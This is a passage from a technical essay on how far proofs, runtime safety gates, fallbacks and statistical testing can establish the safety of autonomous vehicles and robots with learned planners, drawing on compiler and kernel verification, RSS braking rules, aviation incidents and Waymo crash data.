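Most bugs were in the compiler's last steps, which CompCert's proof doesn't cover. The proof stops at an internal description of the processor's instructions. Unverified code then expands some of these instructions into longer sequences and prints the result as text for an assembler. One extended version of CompCert printed "and" where the description contained "nand", which gives the opposite result. CompCert itself printed the inputs of some combined multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. On four processor families, it also expanded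 a memory-copying operation incorrectly when two values shared a register, and gave no warning when compiling the faulty program.

Monniaux and Boulmé attribute these bugs to tedious code with many cases and no systematic tests. The errors were also harder to notice because the instructions involved were rare. Randomly generated programs exposed the "nand" bug. A gate as simple as the braking rule uses few kinds of instruction, so engineers can test each one or compare the machine code with the source by hand.

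Other teams verify the compiler's output instead of the compiler. Klein (2009) lists a correct compiler among the assumptions behind the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the compiled kernel on some processor architectures, so the compiler and linker no longer need to be trusted there. Gernot Heiser, who led seL4's design, said one reason for not using CompCert was that its proof and seL4's might use different interpretations of C. Engineers who verify a gate's source code with one tool and compile it with a separately verified compiler face the same risk, even if both proofs are correct.

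### Where verified code meets the rest of the system

Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar, which also keep copies of data on several computers. They read the code and documentation, compared the systems with one another and ran tests that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced operating-system errors. They found 16 bugs:

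| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Connecting code between the verified program and the network, disk or libraries | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The protocols are the rules by which the computers agree on the data, and programmers often get them wrong. The researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs during more than eight months of work and found none, which is good evidence that verification helped. Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang.

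Verdi relied on a single read from the network returning a complete request, but networks can deliver a request in pieces, and a partial one crashed the server. A gate that receives its distance in a message could have the same bug. Another crash happened in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not model.

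Two of the bugs in the verification tools could cause them to pass incorrect programs. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the unverified parts, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Their sample is small, and the three systems were research prototypes. The researchers also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in compilers or operating systems.

### The operating system and the processor

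A gate often shares a computer with its planner, so it needs an operating system that prevents the planner from altering its memory. The proof of seL4 covers this protection. Its developers list what they still assume:

- About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code on ARM processors are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
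- No device other than the processor and its memory-management unit accesses memory directly, or any that does behaves properly.

The last assumption matters for learned planners because neural networks often run on a graphics processor, which can read and write memory without going through the main processor. A faulty driver could direct the graphics processor to overwrite the kernel or the gate. The developers say the proof holds with such devices only if engineers verify their drivers.

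The kernel's developers also admit that one part of the proof, about how the kernel itself uses virtual memory, relies on people having identified all the necessary conditions. Even if the proof is correct, cosmic rays can change a bit in memory. The developers consider such assumptions much more likely to cause problems than an error in the proof checker.

### When the gate and the fallback stop together

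If the gate and the fallback are programs on the same computer, a crash of the operating system can stop both. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the complex controller.

Even a short interruption can cause a collision. In the earlier braking example, the vehicle had accelerated to 20.2 m/s and had seven millimetres to spare. If a computer crash made it keep the same acceleration for one more 0.1-second period, it would brake too late and hit the obstacle at about 5.7 m/s, even with full braking.

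Abdi and colleagues change the order of work within each cycle. The fallback runs first and places its safe command in the buffer that feeds the motor. The planner runs next, and the gate runs last. If the planner's command passes, the gate replaces the safe command with it. If the planner or the gate hangs, the safe command is already in the buffer.

The fallback can still hang, so a hardware timer called a watchdog restarts the whole computer unless a monitoring program confirms in time that the fallback has finished. The computer then reloads its software from read-only memory and runs the interrupted tasks again.

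The repeated work can itself cause delays. In the paper's example, three tasks take 1, 2 and 4 units of time and repeat every 3, 8 and 22 units. They normally meet every deadline, but a single restart just before time 10 makes the third task miss its deadline at time 22, even if the restart takes no time. Abdi and colleagues therefore calculate in advance whether the critical tasks can finish despite a restart.

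If the motor might hold the planner's last command during a restart, the braking rule also has to allow for the longest possible gap between decisions. With a gap of one second instead of 0.1 seconds, the distance required in the example rises from 36.0 to 61.3 metres.

The design assumes that a fault can stop the gate and the fallback from answering but cannot change their answers. If an operating-system error changed the stored braking rate from 6 to 60 m/s², the gate would admit dangerous plans, and the watchdog would not restart the computer because the gate would still answer on time.

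## Do the rule and the fallback fit the real world?

On a wet road, the braking gate can admit a plan that ends in a crash even though its theorem is true. Suppose the vehicle is again travelling at 20 m/s and the planner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The obstacle is 37 metres away, and the wet surface has cut the true braking rate from 6 to 4 m/s². The gate still uses *b* = 6, so it calculates that the vehicle needs 36.0 metres and admits the plan. One period later, the vehicle is moving at 20.2 m/s with 34.99 metres left. Even if the fallback now brakes as hard as the road allows, stopping takes 51 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

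The theorem does not apply to this vehicle, because its brakes fall short of *b*. A model monitor like Mitsch and Platzer's would detect the weak braking only after braking had begun. That is too late, because the vehicle would still collide at about 10 m/s even if it braked fully from the whole 37 metres away.

Engineers could set *b* to 4 m/s², and the gate would then require 53.0 metres. For ice, they might need 1 m/s², which raises the distance to 206 metres. A gate with this lower value of *b* would be sound in all three conditions, but on a dry road it would reject the proposal even when the available distance was nearly six times what the vehicle needs.

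### A driving rule built on assumptions about other drivers

The obstacle in the braking example stands still. In traffic, the car ahead is usually moving, so the rule also needs a figure for how hard that car might brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for this setting, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

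RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base this aim on the legal duty to take reasonable care. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from driving into it.

For one car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

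or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rear car takes a response time ρ to start braking and may accelerate at up to *a* until then. It then brakes at *b* or more, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*.

The first three terms are the braking gate's rule, with ρ in place of *T*. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance, because that car keeps moving while it brakes.

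For example, if both cars travel at 20 m/s, the rear car's earlier figures still apply, and *B* is 8 m/s², the front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the required gap shrinks from 36.0 to 11.0 metres. If the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres, and the rear car hits it at about 7.7 m/s.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake, and that the proof no longer holds if it can brake harder than *B*. Raising *B* covers more cars but widens the required gap. With no limit on *B*, the last term vanishes and the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They conclude that regulators should set the values, and that these could differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

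*Slow Down, Move Over* explains that when two cars approach each other in one lane, RSS sets the safe distance on the even stronger assumption that both will brake. The two share responsibility. If the oncoming driver never brakes, no distance is large enough.

RSS can serve directly as a gate. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) places it in the Simplex architecture. The decision module switches control to a predetermined braking response when the gap becomes too small, and back to the planner once the gap is more than large enough.

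### How far the distances vary

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what a car would have to know to use the RSS formula. Intel, which owned Mobileye, employed Weast and paid for the research, so this criticism came from people who wanted RSS to work.

Koopman and colleagues first found that the formula misses some collisions that happen while both cars are still moving, because it compares only where they come to rest. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s when the front car starts braking at 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for half a second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of zero because the rear car would stop much sooner. But the rear car gains half a metre on the front car before it reacts, and another half metre before its speed falls to that of the front car, so it needs a gap of one metre. The original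 proof assumes that the front car has the stronger brakes. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for the other case.

Their main criticism concerns the parameters. Most cars cannot brake harder than 1 *g* (9.8 m/s²), but an owner can fit better tyres or brakes. The rear car's own braking is also uncertain, because brakes fade when they overheat, a downhill slope reduces deceleration, and a bend uses up some of the tyres' grip. Two cars on the same snowy road may even have different grip if one follows the cleared tracks and the other drives slightly to the side. These problems would remain even with perfect sensors.

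Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap at 25 m/s (90 km/h) for different ranges of braking ability, using the worst case in each range. The table shows some of their results.

| Rear car's braking | Front car brakes at 0.3–0.5 *g* | Front car brakes at 0.7–1.0 *g* | Front car brakes above 1 *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 *g* | 8.8 m | 40.5 m | 72.4 m |
| 0.3–0.4 *g* | 68.2 m | 100.1 m | 131.9 m |
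| 0.05–0.1 *g* (ice) | 663.5 m | 695.3 m | 727.2 m |

A single rule for all these conditions would keep cars more than 700 metres apart on a dry summer road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry road or steep icy road, and proving the rule separately for each. Engineers can also physically test the worst case in each region. The car estimates which region it is in and applies the matching distance.

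The proof for each region is then as strong as before, but the car may choose the wrong region. It also has to choose early, because a car that discovers ice when it is 40 metres behind another cannot open a gap of 695 metres in time. Koopman and colleagues would therefore have the car slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if no sensor has detected ice. The program that chooses the region is part of the trusted base.

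*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends the use of assumed limits. Human drivers also assume that the car ahead will not brake as hard as a racing car, and traffic would barely move if they did not. On this view, the limits reflect what a society accepts as reasonable and foreseeable, and each place can adjust them to its own expectations.

This is a good answer for the front car's braking, because a regulator can decide how hard one driver may expect another to brake, and that limit also determines who is to blame when someone exceeds it. It does not help with the rear car's brakes, because a convention cannot make a car stop faster on ice. If engineers overestimate *b*, the car can cause the kind of accident that RSS was meant to rule out.

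Measurement can replace some of the guesses. *SafeCast* (2025), a traffic forecasting system, estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recorded paths of road users instead of fixing them in advance. But these recordings contain mostly ordinary driving, so the estimated limits may be well below what a vehicle can do. A gate that updated its limits this way would also no longer be frozen.

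### Three aircraft whose logic followed its rule

A rule can fit the world badly even when its numbers are right. It usually tests something a computer can measure, as a stand-in for an event that matters. Three airliners show what can happen when the measurement does not match the event. None had a learned planner, but each relied on simple, fixed logic of the kind engineers would put in a gate.

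On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, approached Warsaw after a warning of windshear (a sudden change in the wind). The pilot flew faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the aircraft touched down so lightly that its left landing-gear leg did not compress far enough for the computer to register a landing. The spoilers (wing panels that help slow an aircraft) and thrust reversers deployed about nine seconds late. At 70 m/s, an aircraft covers 630 metres in that time. The A320 ran off the end of the runway, and Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* records that two of the 70 people aboard died.

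The rule used compression of the landing gear to detect that the aircraft was on the ground, but a fast, gentle landing didn't compress the gear enough. Interlocks like this one exist because reverse thrust in the air can be disastrous, so withholding it is the safe choice in flight. On the runway, however, withholding it took away much of the crew's means of stopping.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) describes how American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled near West Palm Beach, Florida, on 12 May 1997, rolled steeply left and right and fell more than 3,000 feet. During the fall, the main flight displays went blank for two to three seconds, which the first officer said happened "when the situation was at its gravest". During that time, the pilots had only the standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude.

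The computers that draw the displays checked whether their data was plausible. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, they treated the data as unreliable, reset and ran a self-test. The rule used a high roll rate as a sign of faulty data, but in this case the data was correct because the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

The NTSB (1997) gives the accident's probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and then to use the proper stall recovery technique. The reset did not start the emergency, but it removed information while the pilots were trying to recover, and the NTSB asked for new software that would not reset the displays during such an upset.

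Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, also discuss this flight. They give the same threshold as the NTSB's letter, but they say the reset was in an avionics bus, a data link between the aircraft's computers, whereas the NTSB places it in the display computers. They call the monitor's action "inappropriate" rather than "incorrect" because the monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, so a proof that its code met the specification would have succeeded.

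On 8 February 2005, a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340, G-VATL, was flying from Hong Kong to London when one engine ran out of fuel over the Netherlands. A second engine began to lose power a few minutes later. The aircraft had enough fuel to reach London, but it was in the wrong tanks. The pilots opened valves that connect the tanks, the second engine recovered, and they landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

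The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) found that automatic fuel transfer had stopped almost eight hours earlier. Two computers managed the fuel, one in charge and the other in reserve. The one in charge had probably lost the ability to control the pumps and valves and to send warnings. The reserve computer did not take over, perhaps because it rated its own health as worse than the other's.

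A separate device could detect low fuel and send a back-up signal. The flight warning computer used that signal only if both fuel computers had failed. Because the reserve computer was still sending fuel quantities, the warning computer classed at least one as working, and the pilots saw no warning.

The rule tested whether both fuel computers had failed, as a stand-in for the loss of the normal warning. On this flight, the normal warning was lost while one computer still appeared to be working. The warning computer's logic worked as specified, but the fuel computers had software errors, one of which stopped a built-in check from shutting down the faulty unit.

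Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers ignored the back-up signal to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers could judge the fuel level more accurately. If so, this precaution suppressed a warning that the crew needed. After the incident, Airbus added wiring and changed the software so that either source could trigger the warning.

### Choosing what to check

Littlewood and Rushby conclude from the two flights they discuss that engineers can aim for a monitor whose code always follows its rule, but not for a rule that always matches the event. The match may be good on one occasion and bad on the next, so it has to be measured as a reliability. Verifying the code more thoroughly does not improve the match.

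They recommend taking rules from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use, rather than from a component's detailed requirements. On G-VATL, such a monitor would have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. The distribution is closer to the real danger than a low level in one tank, and checking it would have revealed the problem hours earlier.

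According to the investigators, the fuel computers already had a warning of this kind. It should have appeared seven minutes after the transfers stopped, when the tank for the first engine fell below 17,200 kg with fuel still in the centre tank, but it had to pass through the same failed outputs as the other warnings. So the better rule would have helped only in a monitor that did not depend on those computers.

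### When the fallback causes the harm

The braking proof counts stopping as safe because its model contains only the vehicle and an obstacle ahead. On a real road, a second car might be 15 metres behind, also travelling at 20 m/s. If the gate rejects a harmless plan, perhaps because a shadow was misclassified as an obstacle, the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks from 15 metres to 12 during that second. The rear car is then 6 m/s faster and remains so while both slow down, so it hits the first car two seconds later.

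The collision would not have happened without the gate. Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible because they followed too closely, but the gate's theorem doesn't cover blame or injury. A claim that the gate makes driving safer therefore has to account for how the fallback affects everyone nearby and how often the gate triggers it unnecessarily.

The harm from a needless fallback varies greatly. Littlewood and Rushby note that a false fuel alarm on G-VATL would have led the pilots through a standard troubleshooting procedure. On Flight 903, the system responded to a false alarm by blanking the displays during a stall. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this kind of monitor was probably unsuitable there, and that designers should have considered larger changes, such as a fault-tolerant bus or checksums that detect corrupted data directly.

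A fallback can also be right for one event and wrong for another that looks similar to the software. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. In its recall report to the US road-safety regulator the following month, Cruise said the software had classified the collision as a side impact and responded, as it was designed to, by pulling over.

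Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another accident. The rule used the type of impact to judge whether the car could safely move after a collision. With a person under the car, the only safe action was to stay still. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this behaviour. Once a system has two fallbacks, it needs a rule for choosing between them, and engineers have to verify and validate that rule too.

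### A fallback that suits its setting

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved an unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, has an easier task than a safety gate for a self-driving car. The ground stays still, while other cars brake and change lanes. Its fallback is also the same every time. It rolls the wings level and pulls up, which is nearly always better than staying on course when a jet is about to hit the ground.

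Needless activation is still a danger, since fighter pilots fly low on purpose and a sudden pull-up could ruin a mission or injure the crew. The system's developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third, so the system waits to act until a crash is imminent.

The 2016 recovery illustrates this order. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude" just before the jet passed 11,000 feet, and at around 8,000 feet it told the pilot to pull up. The instructor in another aircraft was also shouting over the radio. Auto GCAS took control only after these warnings failed, so a conscious pilot would have had several chances to recover first.

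The system had been in service for less than two years at the time. One recovery is strong evidence that the manoeuvre can work in a real emergency, but measuring how often the system activates needlessly would require records of ordinary flights. Waiting also leaves little height to spare. If a damaged or heavily loaded jet climbed less steeply than the system predicted, the pull-up could begin too late, just as the braking gate acts too late on a wet road.

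## How much can testing establish?

A test runs the real machine, so it can expose an error in anything the machine depends on, including things nobody thought to model. For example, if the gate assumes a braking rate that is too high for wet ground, one hard stop on a wet test track would reveal the error.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a case in which assessors were checking what a moderately critical program depended on. Its developer assured them that it deliberately made no use of GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

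Operation also reveals hardware faults. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the most serious crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. The crash it judged most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, which a proof about the driving software would not have covered.

Requirements can be missing too. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), officials in some of the largest US cities hesitate to admit Waymo partly because they worry it will disrupt traffic. The braking gate's rule does not cover this, and people may not write the missing requirement until they see traffic back up.

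A single failed test can refute the claim that a gate is safe. Passed tests support the claim only gradually.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

Suppose a gate has a fixed probability *p* of failing on each trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long run of passes would be surprising. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

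(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. The 95% describes the reliability of the method, since a gate with a failure probability of 3/*n* would pass all *n* trials only about one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

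To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 demands, the gate has to pass about 3,000 trials. If a demand means a dangerous proposal that the braking gate should reject, a test rig that produces one every ten seconds would finish in just over eight hours.

A gate that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 28,000 demands. If the gate fails once during testing and engineers leave it unchanged, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they need about 4,700 trials in total.

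For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/t on λ. Aircraft flight controls may have to meet a target of one failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would need 342 years.

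### What the formula assumes

The trials must represent real use. The operational profile is the frequency of each kind of input in use, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the profile in the tests must be identical to the future one, not just similar. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its critical job. Records of normal operation will usually not include that combination. If the combination occurs occasionally in a new application, the software will fail there, however long the earlier record was. A gate's profile also depends on what its planner proposes, so retraining the planner can change the profile.

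The trials must also be independent. The braking gate decides ten times a second, so it makes a million decisions in 28 hours of driving. Successive decisions involve almost the same speed and distance, so a gate that gets one right will nearly always get the next one right. Counting each decision as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Counting each separate approach to an obstacle as one trial is safer.

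Testers must notice every failure. If the gate admits a dangerous plan and the obstacle then moves out of the way, a tester who counts only crashes will record a pass.

Finally, the failure probability must stay constant, so the system cannot change during the test. If engineers repair a fault, they must restart the count.

### Two arguments against testing for one in a billion

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no statistical method makes the reliability targets for life-critical software testable. For example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would take, on average, 10 billion hours to fail, or 1.14 million years. Testing ten thousand copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more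 than ten.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a Bayesian argument, which uses the test results to update a prior belief about the failure rate. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) restates the result that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another t₀ hours.

One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible before the test. After t₀ hours without a failure, the belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), which makes high rates unlikely. The chance of surviving a further *t* hours at a given rate is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the density gives

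t₀/(t₀ + t)

which equals one half when t = t₀. For a ten-hour flight to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, t₀ must be about 10 billion hours, the same as Butler and Finelli's figure.

Both arguments are about what engineers can demonstrate before a system enters service. A system may be that reliable, and Littlewood notes that some have shown very high reliability in use, but nobody could have established that reliability by testing beforehand.

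### Why debugging records do not shorten the wait

Developers usually find and repair many faults before the final test, and ignoring that history seems wasteful. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate and extends the curve to the current version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on fewer than 0.1% with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 removals, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. That is less than a third of the original 1.14 million years, but still too long for the model to be useful in practice. For five other programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

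The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, and we cannot tell from past failures whether the latest repair did. For safety-critical software, Littlewood conservatively advises treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free running since the last change, so the 3/n formula applies again.

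### Why separately written versions do not help enough

Another idea is to have several teams write the program from the same specification and use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Modest testing of each version would then support a claim of a far lower failure rate for the combined system.

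Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent, and that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Versions fail together partly because programmers make similar mistakes, but Littlewood also gives the subtler reason that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and no others. Two given versions then fail together on one input in 10,000, even if the teams never influenced each other. Each version fails on one input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, they would fail together on only one in a million.

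Measuring the rate of joint failures directly takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Engineers who tested them for 100 years would still probably see no joint failure, and might conclude that the versions were independent.

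Littlewood says that experiments consistently show that separate versions still improve reliability, but engineers cannot tell by how much in a particular case.

### Modest targets and small programs

Many safety functions have easier targets. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that even a rough figure can change where engineers focus. In his example, a system fails if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third component fails. The backup has a failure rate of 1 in 100 and the third component 1 in 100,000. If engineers assume that the program practically never fails, they will try to improve the third component. If they can justify only 1 in 100 for the program, it and its backup fail together about 1 time in 10,000, so engineers should work on those two first.

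Supporting a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million tests. Ashmore's equipment ran and checked 320 tests a second on each processor core, comparing every answer with an executable specification, so a single core could finish in about four hours.

Testers can try every input to some small programs. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 134 million inputs, which Ashmore says a 32-core computer could cover within a day. The result does not depend on the operational profile, because the test covers every input. The braking gate would have only 16.8 million inputs if it received speed, distance and acceleration as 8-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, it would have about 8 × 10²⁸, far too many to try.

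Butler and Finelli's argument seems not to apply to a fast gate. In 3 billion hours, the braking gate would make about 10¹⁴ decisions. Without checking the answers, Ashmore's equipment could run about a million cases a second per core, so 32 cores would cover those decisions in about 39 days. Checking every answer at his rate would take more than 300 years, although a faster checker might make this practical.

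The operational profile would still be a problem. One failure in a billion hours is one wrong decision in 36 trillion, so the testers would need to know how often equally rare combinations of speed, distance and proposal occur on the road, and no traffic record is long enough to establish this. Their test would also cover only the code, for which a proof can already give stronger evidence, and not the brakes or sensors.

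The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England shows how much testing even a modest target requires. According to Littlewood, the software that shuts down its reactor was originally meant to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The tests before licensing were extensive but were not a statistically representative sample of real demands. Experts considered these tests, an analysis of the code and evidence about its development, and agreed that together they supported only one failure in 1,000 demands. A reassessment of the rest of the plant's safety case showed that this was enough. Engineers later ran a statistical test of the size needed for the original target, which is 46,000 demands without a failure for 99% confidence.

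### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The experts at Sizewell combined their evidence informally. Bayesian methods do the same job with explicit probabilities.

Suppose an engineer has read a gate's proof and code and is 90% sure that it has no faults. If it does have one, she expects it to fail on one demand in 1,000. The gate then passes 3,000 trials without a failure. A faulty gate would have a 5% chance of doing so, so by Bayes' rule, her probability of a fault falls from 10% to about 0.5%. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 180,000. The 3/n formula ignores her earlier evidence and gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000.

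Most of this gain comes from the initial 90% confidence that the gate is free of faults, which the trials did not justify. A colleague who starts out only 10% confident would estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 3,200 after the same 3,000 passes, more than fifty times higher.

Littlewood points out that the starting figure is hard to choose because it is hard to decide how much each kind of evidence is worth, and because different kinds may overlap. A clean code analysis, for example, may add little after a successful test. Formal methods for combining probabilities keep an expert's judgements consistent with one another but don't ensure that they are correct. Competent engineers have sometimes judged well, as the safety records of then-recent civil aircraft showed, and sometimes badly, as with the Ariane 5 rocket.

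### Seven collisions in a million simulations

In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) studied networks that generate various possible paths for a robot from inputs such as images or text. These networks often have millions of parameters, while the tools for verifying neural networks can handle only a few hundred neurons, so simulation may appear to be the only way to check learned planners.

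In one experiment, a neural controller flew a simulated quadcopter past an obstacle, following a path from a learned planner. A million random simulations produced seven collisions. At that rate, a test of 10,000 flights would have a 93% chance of containing no collisions. The 3/n bound from such a test, at most three collisions per 10,000 flights, would be correct, but the testers would not know that collisions could happen or what caused them.

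The team also calculated a region guaranteed to contain every position the modelled quadcopter could reach. The region overlapped the obstacle, which gave an immediate warning of a possible collision. The overlap was not proof, because such regions also include positions the quadcopter cannot reach. The seven simulated collisions confirmed that the modelled quadcopter could hit the obstacle.

Nath and colleagues also tested a learned safety filter called a neural control barrier function. A barrier function assigns each state a number indicating whether it is safe, and the filter overrides commands that would push this number past the safety limit. If the conditions on the function hold in every state, they work like the invariant in the braking proof. However, training typically enforces them only at sampled states, so they can fail between the samples. On a simulated wheeled robot, only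 46.4% of 1,000 runs with the filter stayed safe. That percentage may not apply elsewhere, because it comes from one filter on one task, tested by researchers who were proposing a rival method. The gaps between samples are a more general problem, which remains until someone verifies the trained function.

The rival method verifies a small neural controller that follows a fixed path from the planner, not the planner itself. The certificate covers a fixed number of time steps, typically 100, and holds for every starting state within a stated range and every disturbance up to a stated size. For one quadcopter model, the starting position could vary by up to 15 centimetres in each direction. When the robot is running, the system gets a new path from the planner and follows the most similar path in its certified library.

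In a test with a vision-language model as the planner, the controller safely followed the planner's new paths in only 8 of 50 trials. With the certified paths, the team could guarantee safety from every starting point in the same range, as long as the robot and obstacles matched the model used for certification.

The simulations could not check whether the real robot moves as predicted, because they relied on a model of its motion, just as the certificate did. In some experiments, that model was a trained network, so the certificate described a robot that behaves exactly as the network predicts. A physical test can expose an inaccurate model. A real wheeled robot stayed inside the calculated region in the team's tests, but those tests covered only two tasks.

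### What 271 million driverless miles can bound

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas by the end of June 2026. They had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The company estimates that this is 55 fewer such crashes, or 95% fewer, which implies that its cars had about three.

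With three events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 7.75/n, or 0.029 per million miles. That is about a seventh of the human figure, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Crashes causing any reported injury were more common, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, and their rate can be estimated more precisely.

Fatal crashes are too rare to analyze the same way. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. Even if there had been none, the 3/n formula could only show that their rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

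The mileage is also far short of what a one-in-a-billion target requires. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, they have driven for about 14 million hours. Driving the required 3 billion hours at that speed would cover 60 billion miles. Infobae reports that the total grew by 50 million miles in the quarter between Waymo's last two reports. At that pace, the fleet would need about 300 years to reach 60 billion.

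An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin for crashes in general. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind that people normally report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

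Critics cited by Infobae object that the average human-driven car is older and has less safety equipment, so the comparison may mostly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study, then under peer review, of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. Koopman, who helped identify the problems with the RSS braking limits, warns that summary figures can also hide unusual cases and minor incidents.

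These rates cover the whole service, including the planner, the onboard checks and the remote staff who assist the cars, so they do not measure how often the checking layer fails. They also apply only where the cars drove. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its cities have little snow.

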